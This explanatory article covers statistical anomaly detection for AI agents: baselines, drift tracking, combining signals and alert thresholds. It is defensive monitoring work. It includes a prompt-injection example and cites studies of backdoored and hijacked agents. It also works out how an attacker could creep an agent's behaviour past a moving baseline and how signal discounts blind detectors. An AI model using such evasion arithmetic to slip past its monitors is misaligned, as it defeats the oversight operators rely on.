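# Anomaly detection for AI agents: compound scores, behavioural baselines and detection latency

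## What does anomaly detection for AI agents look for?

Anomaly detection is the search for patterns in data that differ from expected behaviour. Banks use it to spot stolen credit cards, doctors to find irregular heartbeats in an electrocardiogram, and network operators to notice intruders. A newer use is monitoring AI agents, which use a language model to carry out a task in several steps by calling tools. Tools are software functions that do things like query a database or send an email. An agent that has worked well for months may start to behave differently because of an error, an attack, a software update or a goal it has misread, and its operator wants to find out early. Research on this is at an early stage. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies of agents' logs and found that only nine of them aimed mainly to detect anomalies.

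At each step of a task, the language model receives the goal, the list of available tools and the history so far, and picks the next action. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) write this in *TraceAegis* as *a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ, *G*, *T*), where *h*ₜ is the history of actions and results up to step *t*, *G* is the goal, *T* is the set of tools, and π is the agent's policy for choosing an action. The history contains whatever the tools returned, so a bad result can change what the agent does next. The bad result can be a mistake, as in Liu and colleagues' hypothetical example of a medical triage tool that maps "cough" to the psychiatry department. It can also come from an attack, in which somebody plants an instruction in the tool's output and the agent obeys it.

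Suppose a company runs two agents. The support agent answers customers' questions and averages 5 tool calls per session, with a standard deviation of 1 (roughly, how far a typical session is from the average). It also reads an average of 10 customer records per session, with a standard deviation of 2. The coding agent fixes bugs and averages 100 tool calls per session, with a standard deviation of 20. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

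### One session through the pipeline

When a customer writes to the support agent about a late delivery, logging software records a trace, which is a time-stamped record of the session's messages, tool calls, arguments and results. The logging code can run inside the agent's own software, where it has access to the most context, or at a gateway between the agent and its tools. Liu and colleagues chose the gateway for their detector because operators often cannot obtain an agent's prompts or internal reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that most logging systems keep inputs, outputs and context, but fewer keep the agent's stated reasoning or the permissions under which it acted.

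The monitor computes signals from the trace, each of which is a single quantity, such as tool calls per session. This session has 6 tool calls and 40 records read.

Next comes the comparison with a baseline, a statistical description of normal behaviour that the monitor has learnt from past traces. For the support agent the baseline is just the two averages and standard deviations above. The usual yardstick is the z-score, the distance of a value from the baseline mean in standard deviations:

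z = (value − mean) / standard deviation

Six tool calls give a z-score of (6 − 5) / 1 = 1, which is unremarkable. Forty records give (40 − 10) / 2 = 15, which is far outside the agent's normal range. Each agent has to be compared with its own baseline, since 100 tool calls would give the support agent a z-score of 95 and the coding agent a z-score of 0.

The monitor then merges the signals into one compound score. The crudest of several methods is to keep the largest z-score, here 15. If the operator has set the alert threshold at 4, the monitor raises an alert. Some detectors output only a label, normal or anomalous. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) point out in *Anomaly Detection*, a survey that predates AI agents, that analysts can choose the cut-off directly with a score but not with a label.

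A reviewer now opens the trace to find out what happened. Wang and colleagues call this diagnosis and treat it as separate from detection, because a detector can flag a session without identifying the step that went wrong. In this case, the reviewer finds an instruction planted in the customer's message that tells the agent to look up everyone in the same postcode. The last step is containment, which means stopping the agent or revoking its access to the database.

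By then, the agent has read the 40 records. A monitor that scores only finished sessions can limit only what happens afterwards. Of the nine anomaly-detection studies in Wang and colleagues' survey, four describe methods that can produce a result while the agent is still running.

### Unusual and wrong

If the reviewer had found that the customer was a travel agency with 40 passengers on one booking, the score would still have been 15. That session would be an anomaly, meaning behaviour that is improbable under the baseline, but not a deviation, meaning a real departure from what the agent should do. A deviation can also occur without an anomaly. If the support agent makes 5 tool calls, reads 10 records and sends the refund to the wrong customer, both z-scores are 0 even though the company has lost money.

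Anomaly detection is useful only if the improbable behaviour a detector measures overlaps enough with the deviations its operator cares about. In security the overlap is poor because attackers adapt their actions to appear normal, as Chandola and colleagues note, and plenty of legitimate work looks strange. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI in cybersecurity, argues that distinguishing a dishonest employee's malice from unusual but legitimate work requires knowledge of the person's role, the current task, the data and the surrounding organisation. A count of records leaves out most of that information.

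Better signals can widen the overlap, but which signals help depends on what makes the behaviour unusual. A single action can be unusual in any context, such as the support agent exporting 5,000 records in one call. Chandola and colleagues call this a point anomaly.

Other actions are odd only in context. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a shopper who spends $100 a week, except at Christmas, when the bill reaches $1,000. Spending $1,000 in a week in July would be a contextual anomaly. Similarly, a refund from the support agent is routine after a complaint about a broken kettle but odd after a question about opening hours, so the monitor must record what the customer asked as well as what the agent did. Liu and colleagues describe a clinic's triage agent that directs a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The agent has followed the same order of tool calls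 many times, but it does not fit this patient.

Anomaly detection also looks for unusual sequences of ordinary actions, which Chandola and colleagues call collective anomalies. For example, the support agent looks up a customer, saves a file, and emails an outside address. It does each of these every day, but never in that order in one session. In the clinic example, the agent normally analyses the symptoms before it calls a department's tool, so calling the department first is a warning sign. Session totals don't detect these anomalies, because changing the order of the tool calls doesn't change the totals. Chandola and colleagues observed in 2009 that most research on algorithms dealt with simple anomalies, while the interesting ones in most applications were complex.

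### Counting the errors

Suppose the support agent runs 1,000 sessions and 20 of them contain a deviation. The monitor's results might look like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a deviation | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Normal sessions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real deviations that raise an alert, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal sessions that raise an alert, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real deviations, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. Even with a false-positive rate of 5%, the reviewer gets about three false alarms for every real deviation flagged.

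The unit matters when comparing published figures. A detector may score sessions, single tool calls or hours of activity, and flagging 5% of tool calls produces many more alerts than flagging 5% of sessions. Some researchers avoid this problem by reporting false alarms per day. Canale (2026) does this in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, arguing that analysts' attention is a security team's scarce resource, and measures the share of attacks each detector finds before it produces ten false positives in a day.

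### Fixed rules and language-model judges

Operators have other ways to check a trace, the oldest of which is a fixed rule, such as one that the support agent may never refund more than $500. A rule works from the first session because it needs no history, and the reviewer can see exactly why it fired. But somebody has to think of it beforehand. Liu and colleagues say they learn from traces because writing a comprehensive set of rules takes a lot of manual work and still leaves gaps.

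The other alternative is to use a language model as a judge. It receives the trace together with the task or a written policy, and assesses whether the agent's actions fit. A judge may catch the refund to the wrong customer, which breaks no rule about amounts and keeps every count at its average. It is also slower and more expensive than arithmetic, and it reads text that an attacker may have written. A longer trace doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues found that the result depends on how the monitoring system selects and arranges the evidence, and that evidence a filter discards too early cannot be recovered.

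Canale compared versions of all three on the same simulated company, which had 200 people, 23 services, about 415,000 log events a day and 26 types of attack. The fixed patterns, 29 descriptions of known-bad events, found 73% of the attacks and raised 4,640 false positives a day. Behavioural baselines for each person, device, service, job and container found 56% and raised 317 false positives a day. When limited to ten false positives a day, the patterns found almost none of the attacks and the baselines found 7%.

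A richer set of rules, which also drew on duty rosters and device inventories, reached 52% within the same limit. However, these rules included a small baseline, because the system learnt during a warm-up period which of them fired on harmless activity and suppressed them there. The language model in Canale's experiments reviewed alerts instead of whole traces. It removed 90% of the false positives that reached it, but it also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the real attacks. It dismissed more of them when attackers put cover stories in log fields they could write to.

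These results come from a simulator with unusually complete logs, and the monitored parties were people, machines and conventional services, not language-model agents. The exact percentages probably do not carry over to AI agents. It seems likely, though, that for AI agents too, a baseline that looks decent on recall alone can be nearly worthless for whoever has to read the alerts.

### From user accounts to agents

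Anomaly detection is much older than language models. Administrators of early shared computers checked activity by hand, looking for things like a login from the account of a colleague on holiday. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a general model for automating this work, which many later intrusion detectors followed. Her system keeps a profile of each user's past activity, compares each new log record with that profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports what does not fit.

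One branch of that work dealt with nearly the same problem as monitoring an agent's tool calls. It examined sequences of system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. Chandola and colleagues explain that normal and malicious programs draw on the same set of calls (183 of them in one version of the SunOS operating system), so a detector has to look at which calls occur together.

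Commercial security products adopted profiles of individual users under the name "user behaviour analytics". In 2015 the research firm Gartner coined the term "user and entity behaviour analytics" for products that also profile devices, applications and servers.

Some of the assumptions behind these products don't hold for agents. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security vendor Exabeam, argues that activity at 3 a.m. is a red flag for an employee but means little for an agent, which may legitimately work around the clock. Exabeam sells monitoring software, but the point is hard to dispute. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have slipped out of human control, still uses a data backup at 03:00 as its example of a likely alert. However, the backup in that example also runs on an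 unauthorised schedule, which is surely a better clue than the hour.

Agents also work faster than people. An agent can contact dozens of services within seconds as part of one ordinary task, so an alert threshold set for human typing speed would trigger constantly. *Signals in the Noise* suggests using tempo to tell whether an AI system is running autonomously or being directed step by step by a person, who pauses to read the results.

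It isn't settled whether agents are easier or harder to profile than people. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) describes agents as more predictable in some respects, because they follow set objectives, but also capable of more sophisticated evasion. Their behaviour can also vary harmlessly. For example, when a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, Liu and colleagues' clinic agent may call the two in either order.

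Agents also write their own queries. A conventional program sends a database the same few queries with different names and dates filled in, so a query that nobody has seen before is good evidence of tampering. An agent may write a new query for every customer, in which case a detector that flags anything new would flag nearly every session. The monitor then has to compare sessions by coarser facts, such as which tables the agent read and how many rows came back.

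## What is normal for one particular agent?

The cheapest arrangement is a single baseline for all of a company's agents, but it works badly when the agents do different jobs. Suppose the company pools equal numbers of sessions from its support agent and its coding agent, which average 5 and 100 tool calls. The pooled mean is 52.5. The pooled variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the average variance within each agent plus the variance between their means:

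(1² + 20²) / 2 + 47.5² ≈ 2,457

That makes the standard deviation about 50, and nearly all of it comes from the difference between the two jobs. A support session with 60 tool calls has a z-score of (60 − 52.5) / 50 = 0.15, compared with (60 − 5) / 1 = 55 on the support agent's own baseline.

*Missing Agent-Specific Anomaly Detection*, by the security vendor Pillar Security, gives a more extreme case, in which an agent that normally makes 5 calls per session makes 200 after an attacker compromises it, and a generic baseline produces no alert. On the pooled figures above, 200 calls would have a z-score of 2.95, which would not trigger an alert at a threshold of 3.

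The experimental evidence is more mixed than this arithmetic suggests. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) used 1,198 traces from agents running on six language models. Half of the traces contained a backdoor, meaning hidden misbehaviour that a particular input sets off. Detectors trained on one model's traces classified 92.7% of that model's traces correctly, but only 49.2% of the other models' traces, which is no better than guessing. But a single detector trained on traces from all six models classified 89.8% correctly. Adding the model's name as an input raised this to 90.6%, a gain of about two traces in a test set of roughly 240.

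So pooling did little harm there. I suspect this is because a classifier trained on labelled attacks, unlike a mean and standard deviation, can learn different rules for different models from the same pooled data. But most operators don't have 100 labelled attacks per model, and Sanna's attacks were synthetic.

### Choosing the signals

*AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) guidance for companies that run agents, recommends monitoring different signals depending on the agent's job: outgoing emails and look-ups across customers for a support agent, commands executed and code changes saved for a coding agent, and queries and table joins for a data-analysis agent.

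*AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection* (Hirschberg, 2026) sorts signals into four categories: tool calls and their order, use of computing resources, access to data, and use of credentials. Hirschberg is a co-founder of ARMO, which sells this kind of monitoring. He points out that a baseline records what an agent actually does, which may be much less than its permissions allow. For example, an agent with access to a whole database may only ever read three tables, so a read from a fourth is worth checking even though it is permitted.

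A signal helps only if abnormal behaviour changes it more than ordinary work does. Tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, are easy to count, but they are a poor signal because their number varies widely between runs of the same task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared four runs of each coding problem on each of eight models, and the most expensive run generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. *TokenCast* (2026) repeated 48 tasks at least eight times each and found that token use varied widely on all four of its benchmarks. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), token use varied so much across ten repetitions of the same prompt on the same code that a 10% difference on a single task could be noise. The number of files the agent read varied even more.

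Choosing the steadiest signals doesn't solve the problem either. In Sanna's experiments, half of the ten timing signals varied by more than 80% between models, although differences between the providers' servers may explain some of this variation. Eight of the fifteen signals describing the sequence of actions barely varied, but on their own they could not separate attacks from normal sessions well.

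### Means, medians and separate profiles

The mean and standard deviation work well when values cluster evenly around the middle, but measurements of agents' work often have a long tail. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. In early January 2026, one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

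A single extreme session can badly distort a baseline built from few sessions. Suppose the support agent's last ten sessions read 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 400 records. The mean is 49 and the standard deviation is 117, so a new session with 40 records is slightly below average. A robust baseline uses the median and the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. Here the median is 10 and the median absolute deviation is 1. Multiplying this deviation by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data. The session with 40 records then has a z-score of (40 − 10) / 1.48, or about 20.

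The measures of centre and spread both need to be robust. *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, from the manual for Amazon's monitoring service, includes a sample query that sets the upper limit at the median plus three ordinary standard deviations, so only the centre is robust. On the ten sessions above, the limit would be 10 + 3 × 117 = 361 records.

Robust statistics also have a drawback. If the session with 400 records was a legitimate group booking, and one session in ten is like that, the median does not reflect them and the monitor flags every one. The operator then needs separate profiles for different kinds of task. The differences between tasks can be very large. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) measured OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, which made no more than 8 calls to the language model on some simple tasks and 103 on a coding task. Token use ranged from 52,000 to 8.4 million.

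An agent may need a new profile when its harness (the software that surrounds the model and runs its tools) changes, even if its model and job stay the same. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of adding the same feature to a program with the same model varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses.

Each split leaves less data per profile, though. Two hundred sessions divided among five tasks and four versions leave ten sessions per profile. For bell-shaped data, a standard deviation estimated from *n* sessions is typically off by about 1/√(2*n*), which is 22% for ten sessions. If the operator sets an alert threshold at 3 standard deviations, it may really be at 2.3 or 3.7, and about 1 in 100 or 1 in 8,000 normal sessions would exceed it. Splitting probably makes sense only where the averages differ by a lot. It is probably also better to take the task label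 from the customer's request than from the agent, since a hijacked agent could report whichever task suits the attacker.

### Amazon's two to four weeks

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* and *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* both recommend collecting two to four weeks of data to establish a baseline. The latter also recommends a warning at 2 standard deviations and a critical alarm at 3. Neither cites evidence for these numbers.

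The figures of two weeks and two standard deviations may come from the software. CloudWatch trains on at most two weeks of data, so it would not use the older half of a four-week record. Its band of expected values is two standard deviations wide by default, according to AWS's set-up instructions. The figures could still be reasonable. Two weeks include each weekday twice, which is about the minimum needed to learn a weekly pattern, though they may miss the end of the month.

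Calendar time is a poor measure of how much a monitor can learn. In two weeks, an agent with 500 sessions a day produces 7,000 traces, while a nightly job produces 14. Rarely used tools require especially long records. *GenericAgent* (2026) found that four tools accounted for 92% of Claude Code's calls in its tests, and many others were used only occasionally. If an agent legitimately needs a tool in one session out of 500, there is a 67% chance that a history of 200 sessions doesn't include it, in which case its first use afterwards will look new.

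If a signal follows a bell curve, 4.6% of normal values lie more than 2 standard deviations from the mean and 0.27% lie more than 3 away. A monitor that checks one signal every five minutes, with warnings at 2 standard deviations and critical alarms at 3, would therefore produce about 13 warnings a day and roughly one critical alarm every 31 hours with nothing wrong. With ten signals on each of ten agents, that becomes 1,300 warnings a day. Long-tailed signals can produce even more false alarms. For data of any shape, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at most 25% of values lie beyond 2 standard deviations and at most 11% beyond 3. An operator would learn more by running the proposed levels over a month of past sessions and counting the alarms.

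### Agents without a history

A monitor needs a warm-up period for each new agent, during which it collects data and its alerts are unreliable. AWS says CloudWatch can take three hours to display a band for a new signal and up to two weeks to train it fully.

Simple multiples of the average can fill the gap. AWS suggests initial thresholds of five times the average tokens per session, three times the usual rate of tool calls, and twice the average cost of a multi-agent workflow. It cites no evidence for these either. A multiple is also stricter for some signals than for others, depending on how much they vary. Three times the average would be 15 calls for the support agent and 300 for the coding agent, both 10 standard deviations above the average. For a signal whose standard deviation is as large as its average, the same multiple is only 2 standard deviations above the average.

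The new agent can also borrow a baseline from a peer group of agents with the same job. Pillar Security recommends baselines for each agent and for each class of agent, and Salesforce's monitor, as *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* describes it, keeps profiles for agents, users and organisations. The operator then has to decide how quickly the agent's own data should replace the group's. A standard statistical answer is a weighted average:

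baseline mean = *w* × own mean + (1 − *w*) × group mean, where *w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of sessions the new agent has completed, and *k* is the variance between one agent's sessions divided by the variance between the agents' means. Suppose the company's support agents average 5 calls per session. Each agent's sessions have a standard deviation of 1, and the agents' means have a standard deviation of 0.5, so *k* = 1 / 0.25 = 4. If a new agent averages 7 calls over its first four sessions, the weight *w* is 0.5 and the baseline mean is 6. After 36 sessions at the same average, *w* is 0.9 and the baseline mean is 6.8. If the agents differed more, with a standard deviation of 2 between their means, *k* would be 0.25 and *w* would be 0.8 after one session.

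This only works if the peers are similar. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained detectors on synthetic traces from four of five domains (email, banking, web, coding and medicine) and tested them on the fifth, which had entirely different tools. One detector combined counts of named tools with general measures such as session length. It flagged 12% to 32% of harmless sessions in domains it had trained on, and 50% to 72% in unfamiliar ones. The training data had no counts for the unfamiliar tools, and the detector's formula turned this absence into a constant that pushed every session towards "attack".

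Abbasi and colleagues then reset the threshold using 200 unlabelled traces from the new domain. This lowered the average rate to between 22% and 31%, but a second detector, which read the sequence of tool calls, now found only 12% to 27% of the attacks. A simpler detector that used no tool names could keep its threshold in four of the five domains, although it raised more false alarms than the combined detector in familiar domains. This suggests borrowing general signals from peer agents, but waiting for the agent's own data before using counts of calls to particular tools.

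### Letting the baseline move

Agents' normal behaviour changes, so a baseline frozen at launch becomes less accurate. One remedy is a rolling window, which keeps only the most recent data. AWS recommends weekly windows for agents that developers are still changing, and windows of a month or longer for stable ones.

Another is the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, trace to a 1959 paper by Roberts. It blends each new value into the existing baseline. With a weight of 0.25 on new data:

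new baseline = 0.25 × new value + 0.75 × old baseline

In an exponentially weighted moving average, each session's influence fades gradually instead of ending when the session leaves a window. The weight given to the newest session is largely a matter of judgement. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, a manual for statistical software, quotes a 1986 paper by Hunter that leaves the choice to the analyst and notes that a smaller weight gives history more influence.

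An EWMA follows a steady drift closely. Suppose the signal rises by *d* at every step, and let *g* be the gap between the latest value and the updated baseline. The next value is *g* + *d* above that baseline, and the next update closes a quarter of the distance, leaving 0.75 × (*g* + *d*). The gap stops growing when *g* = 0.75 × (*g* + *d*), which gives *g* = 3*d*, so the baseline trails the signal by only three steps' worth of drift, however long the drift continues. The average of the last seven values trails by the same amount. If a monitor scores each value before updating the baseline, the gap it measures is 4*d*.

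Suppose the support agent runs one session a day and reads half a record more each time, starting from its usual 10, with the standard deviation held at 2. Leaving out random variation, the z-scores are:

| Day | Records read | z-score, EWMA baseline | z-score, original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 8 | 14 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 16 | 18 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 60 | 1.0 | 25 |

By day 100 the agent reads six times as many records as it used to, but the EWMA baseline has risen too, so the count still scores as normal. With a weight of 0.25 and an alert threshold of 4, an attacker could raise the daily count by just under 2 records every day indefinitely without triggering an alert. A weight of 0.05 would lower that limit to 0.4 records, but the baseline would also adjust more slowly to legitimate changes. After a sudden jump, it takes about 2.4 steps to close half the gap with a weight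 of 0.25, and 13.5 steps with a weight of 0.05.

An AWS blog post presents the ability of moving baselines to follow slow trends as a convenience, because nobody has to adjust the thresholds by hand. AWS's guidance on behaviour claims that these baselines catch drift that fixed thresholds miss. They can do so if the behaviour changes faster than the baseline does. For slower changes, the table shows that fixed thresholds catch drift that moving baselines miss.

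### Keeping a fixed reference

The remedy is to keep a fixed baseline alongside the adaptive one, and to alert when the agent's behaviour deviates too far from either. The adaptive baseline catches sudden changes, and the fixed one shows how much the behaviour has changed since somebody last approved it.

Industrial quality control has long used the EWMA in this way. The SAS procedure compares the moving average of recent values with a fixed mean and standard deviation given as inputs. Averaging cancels some of the random variation, so the limits can be tighter than for single values. In the example above, the moving average would cross a limit of three of its own standard deviations on day 8, while single sessions would reach three standard deviations on day 12.

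*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a fixed reference for groups of cooperating agents. The first 20 interactions are the baseline, and the monitor compares rolling windows of 50 interactions with it. It reports drift when a stability index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. In Rath's tests, the first signs of drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, but the whole study is a simulation, so that figure is weak evidence of how often real agents drift. Twenty interactions is also a small sample to base every later comparison on.

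A fixed baseline also triggers alarms when an agent's work changes for good reasons. *GenericAgent* describes an agent that stores what it learns in memory. Over five repetitions of a task, its running time and token use fell substantially, while those of the comparison agents stayed fairly stable. A detector with a fixed baseline would flag that improvement as an anomaly.

Claude Code shows the same problem in real use. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile length of a stretch of work rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median hardly changed. The rise was smooth across model releases, so keeping a separate profile for each model version would not have accounted for it. Anthropic suggests that users were trusting the tool more and giving it harder tasks. These figures cover all of Claude Code's users, and a single company's agent might change more abruptly.

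Somebody therefore has to decide whether to approve a new reference each time the two baselines diverge. Hirschberg suggests asking whether the change coincides with a recorded software update, whether the agent's other behaviour is unchanged, and whether its use of computing resources is still within the usual range. The update also has to be one that could explain the change. For example, a developer rewording an agent's prompt doesn't explain why the agent starts to use a new set of access rights two hours later. These questions are sensible, but Hirschberg offers no measurements of how often they give the right answer.

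### Upgrades, bad histories and short lives

A model upgrade is the clearest reason to reset a baseline. Sanna recommends retraining the detector immediately after a major upgrade and collecting at least 100 traces from a new model before deployment. The experiments compared different models, not successive versions of one, so an ordinary upgrade may hurt detection less. Still, no detector scored above 54% on a model it had not been trained on, and the one that reached 54% was trained on one OpenAI model and tested on another.

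After an operator updates an agent, the easy option is to wait for an adaptive baseline to adjust. AWS warns that CloudWatch's anomaly detection bands can take several hours to adjust to a sudden change and may produce false alarms meanwhile. Resetting the baseline avoids comparing the new version with the old one, but it starts another warm-up period. Running the new version on past tasks before release would shorten that period, if the operator can do so without sending real emails or issuing real refunds.

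An agent's history may contain deviations. According to AWS, CloudWatch includes spikes from the previous 14 days in the band it learns, so an attack last week can widen what counts as normal this week. Operators can exclude periods from training, but only if they know which ones were bad. Medians help when bad sessions are rare, but not when an agent has misbehaved since its first day. If a new support agent has always read 40 records per session, its own baseline gives that a z-score of 0, while its peers' baseline gives it 15. The peer group is therefore worth keeping after the warm-up.

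Some agents don't run long enough for a monitor to learn what is normal for them. Many companies run software in pods, small units that the Kubernetes system starts and stops as demand changes. Hirschberg says that a pod may last only minutes or a few hours, while learning a profile takes hours or days. A monitor that started over with each pod would spend most of its time learning. He proposes attaching the profile to the deployment, the standing configuration from which Kubernetes creates the pods, so that each new pod starts with the profile built from earlier ones.

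This again pools agents, but they are copies with the same model, prompt and tools, so pooling them makes much more sense than pooling a support agent with a coding agent. It doesn't help with an agent that another agent assembles for a single job, with a prompt and a set of tools that never recur. The operator then has to fall back on a peer group or fixed rules.

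## How are several signals combined into one score?

Once each signal has a baseline, the simplest monitor raises an alert whenever any signal crosses its own threshold. Each added signal then increases the chance of a false alarm. If a monitor checks 15 independent signals, and each crosses its threshold in 1% of normal sessions, about 14% of normal sessions (1 − 0.99¹⁵) raise at least one false alarm.

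The operator could raise the thresholds. For a bell-shaped signal, a threshold of 2.6 standard deviations in either direction gives a false-positive rate of 1%. To bring the total false-positive rate for 15 signals down to 1%, each threshold has to rise to 3.4 standard deviations. This reduces recall. A deviation that shifts one signal by 3 standard deviations crosses the lower threshold 66% of the time and the higher one 34% of the time.

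A compound score can do better than alerts on single signals when a deviation shifts several signals a little. Canale tested this in the simulated company by planting groups of three faint anomalies, a few hours apart, on the same person or service. One group combined a login at an odd hour, a new device and a modest rise in data read. Baselines that alerted on single signals caught 87% of the groups but raised hundreds of false positives a day. One compound score caught 70%, with about 30 false positives a day.

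### Adding the signals up

The most familiar rule is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ

If all the weights are 1 and the signals are independent and normally distributed, dividing the sum by √*k* gives another z-score, so the usual thresholds still apply.

Adding z-scores together can hide one extreme signal among many ordinary ones. The support agent's session with 40 records had a z-score of 15. If the monitor tracked 15 signals and the other 14 were exactly average, the combined z-score would be 15/√15 = 3.9, just under the alert threshold of 4. Signals can also cancel, since z-scores of 2 and −2 add up to 0.

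Adding correlated signals counts the same evidence twice. For two signals, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the sum is 2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, instead of 2 if they were uncorrelated. A threshold the operator meant to set at 3 standard deviations is really at 2.2, and normal sessions cross it about nine times as often.

Someone also has to choose the weights, which means guessing what deviations will look like. Rath's stability index gives 0.30 to the consistency of an agent's responses and 0.25 to its use of tools. An agent that sent customer data to an outsider while writing in its usual style would barely change its response consistency, the most heavily weighted part of the index.

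*KYA* (Quadri, 2026), an open-source system that scores how risky an agent is, limits the effect of a badly chosen weight. It caps each factor, and caps the total at 100. Certain pairs of risk factors multiply the score. Each multiplier is at least 1, so a reassuring combination never cancels a dangerous one, and the product of the multipliers cannot exceed 2. *DriftGuard* (2026), which measures how an agent's stored memories change its behaviour, uses no weights. It separately reports changes in tool choice, arguments and execution order, alongside the effects on security and task completion. This keeps more information, but an operator who wants a single alert threshold still has to combine the numbers.

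### The largest signal, and rules in between

The maximum rule uses the largest z-score as the compound score, so signals with low z-scores can't dilute it. But the rule doesn't account for how many signals are high. A session scores 3 whether all 15 signals are 3 standard deviations above normal or only one is.

Noisy-OR is a compromise. It gives each signal a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and updates a running risk:

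new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − *w*)

Three signals with weights of 0.3 raise the risk from 0 to 0.66, and it can't exceed 1 however many signals there are. Canale's best hand-set version also gives less weight to frequent signals, with *w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10), where *s* is the signal's score and *f* is the number of times its rule fires per day. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day and 0.07 if it fires 100 times.

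Canale fed the same signals into five hand-set rules:

| Rule | Recall | False positives per day | Recall within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 61% | 399 | 2% |
| Maximum | 16% | 0.9 | 16% |
| Noisy-OR | 62% | 290 | 10% |
| Noisy-OR, counting agreement between detectors instead of rules | 58% | 78 | 18% |
| Noisy-OR with discounts for common signals | 62% | 30 | 49% |

The maximum produced less than one false positive a day when ten were allowed, so a lower threshold might have found more attacks. The fourth rule probably helped because several rules within one detector tend to fire on the same event, so their agreement adds little evidence. The discount for common signals helped far more than anything else.

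But that discount can cause missed attacks. When the simulated company installed 300 harmless new programs a day, "never seen before" became a common signal, and recall for attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. An agent that writes its own queries could reduce the weight of "new query" in the same way.

A compound score also depends on how long old evidence counts. Canale let the risk decay over time, and lengthening its half-life from 1 hour to 24 raised false positives from about 10 a day to 120. A score can also combine evidence about an agent with evidence about the user it acts for and the account it uses, since a monitor that scores them separately may find too little evidence against each. Canale's graph-based version passed 40% of each signal's weight on to linked people, devices and services. With a limit of ten false positives a day, this raised recall from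 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems, but only from 63% to 66% for attacks within one layer.

### Combining p-values

Signals with different shapes are easier to compare as p-values. A signal's p-value is the probability that a normal session would produce a value at least as extreme. The statistician Ronald Fisher combined them as follows:

*X*² = −2 × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₖ)

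For normal sessions with independent signals, *X*² follows a chi-square distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom, so it can be converted into a single p-value with a standard table. Three p-values of 0.05 give *X*² = 18.0 and a combined p-value of about 0.006. This is much larger than the product of the three p-values, 0.000125, because many other sets of three p-values have an equally small product.

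If the three signals are tool calls, tokens and running time, they all rise when a customer asks a long question. If they measured exactly the same thing, three p-values of 0.05 would be no stronger evidence than one, and the correct combined p-value would still be 0.05. An operator who set the alert threshold at 0.006 would get false alarms in 5% of normal sessions, about eight times as many as planned.

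Some rules remain valid however the signals depend on each other. The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of signals, which gives 0.15 here. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) cites an older proof that twice the average is also safe, which gives 0.10. But neither value is below 0.05, so the agreement between the three signals has gained the operator nothing. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) is about this cost. It treats the common rules as members of one family:

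*M* = ((*p*₁ʳ + … + *p*ₖʳ) / *k*)^(1/*r*)

With *r* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *r* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which underlies Fisher's method, and as *r* goes to minus infinity it becomes the smallest p-value, which is equivalent to the maximum rule. Choosing a rule therefore largely means deciding how much weight to give the most extreme signal. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) recounts a proof that every rule whose result rises and falls with the individual p-values is the best one for some kind of deviation, and attributes the popularity of the standard rules mostly to convenience.

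Fisher's method also has trouble with counts and yes-or-no signals, even when they are independent. Suppose a monitor watches 20 rarely used tools, and a normal session has a 10% chance of using each one. Only about 1 in 140,000 normal sessions would use ten or more of them. But for a session that uses ten, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.24, because each unused tool has a p-value of 1: every session is at least as extreme as one that doesn't use the tool.

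The usual remedy is the mid-p-value, which counts only half the probability of the observed value. This changes the p-values from 1 and 0.1 to 0.55 and 0.05, and the combined value falls to roughly 0.0015. *Meta-analysis of mid-p-values* (2015) reports this problem in real network data that included a staged attack, where Fisher's method with ordinary p-values failed completely.

### Anomalies on three levels at once

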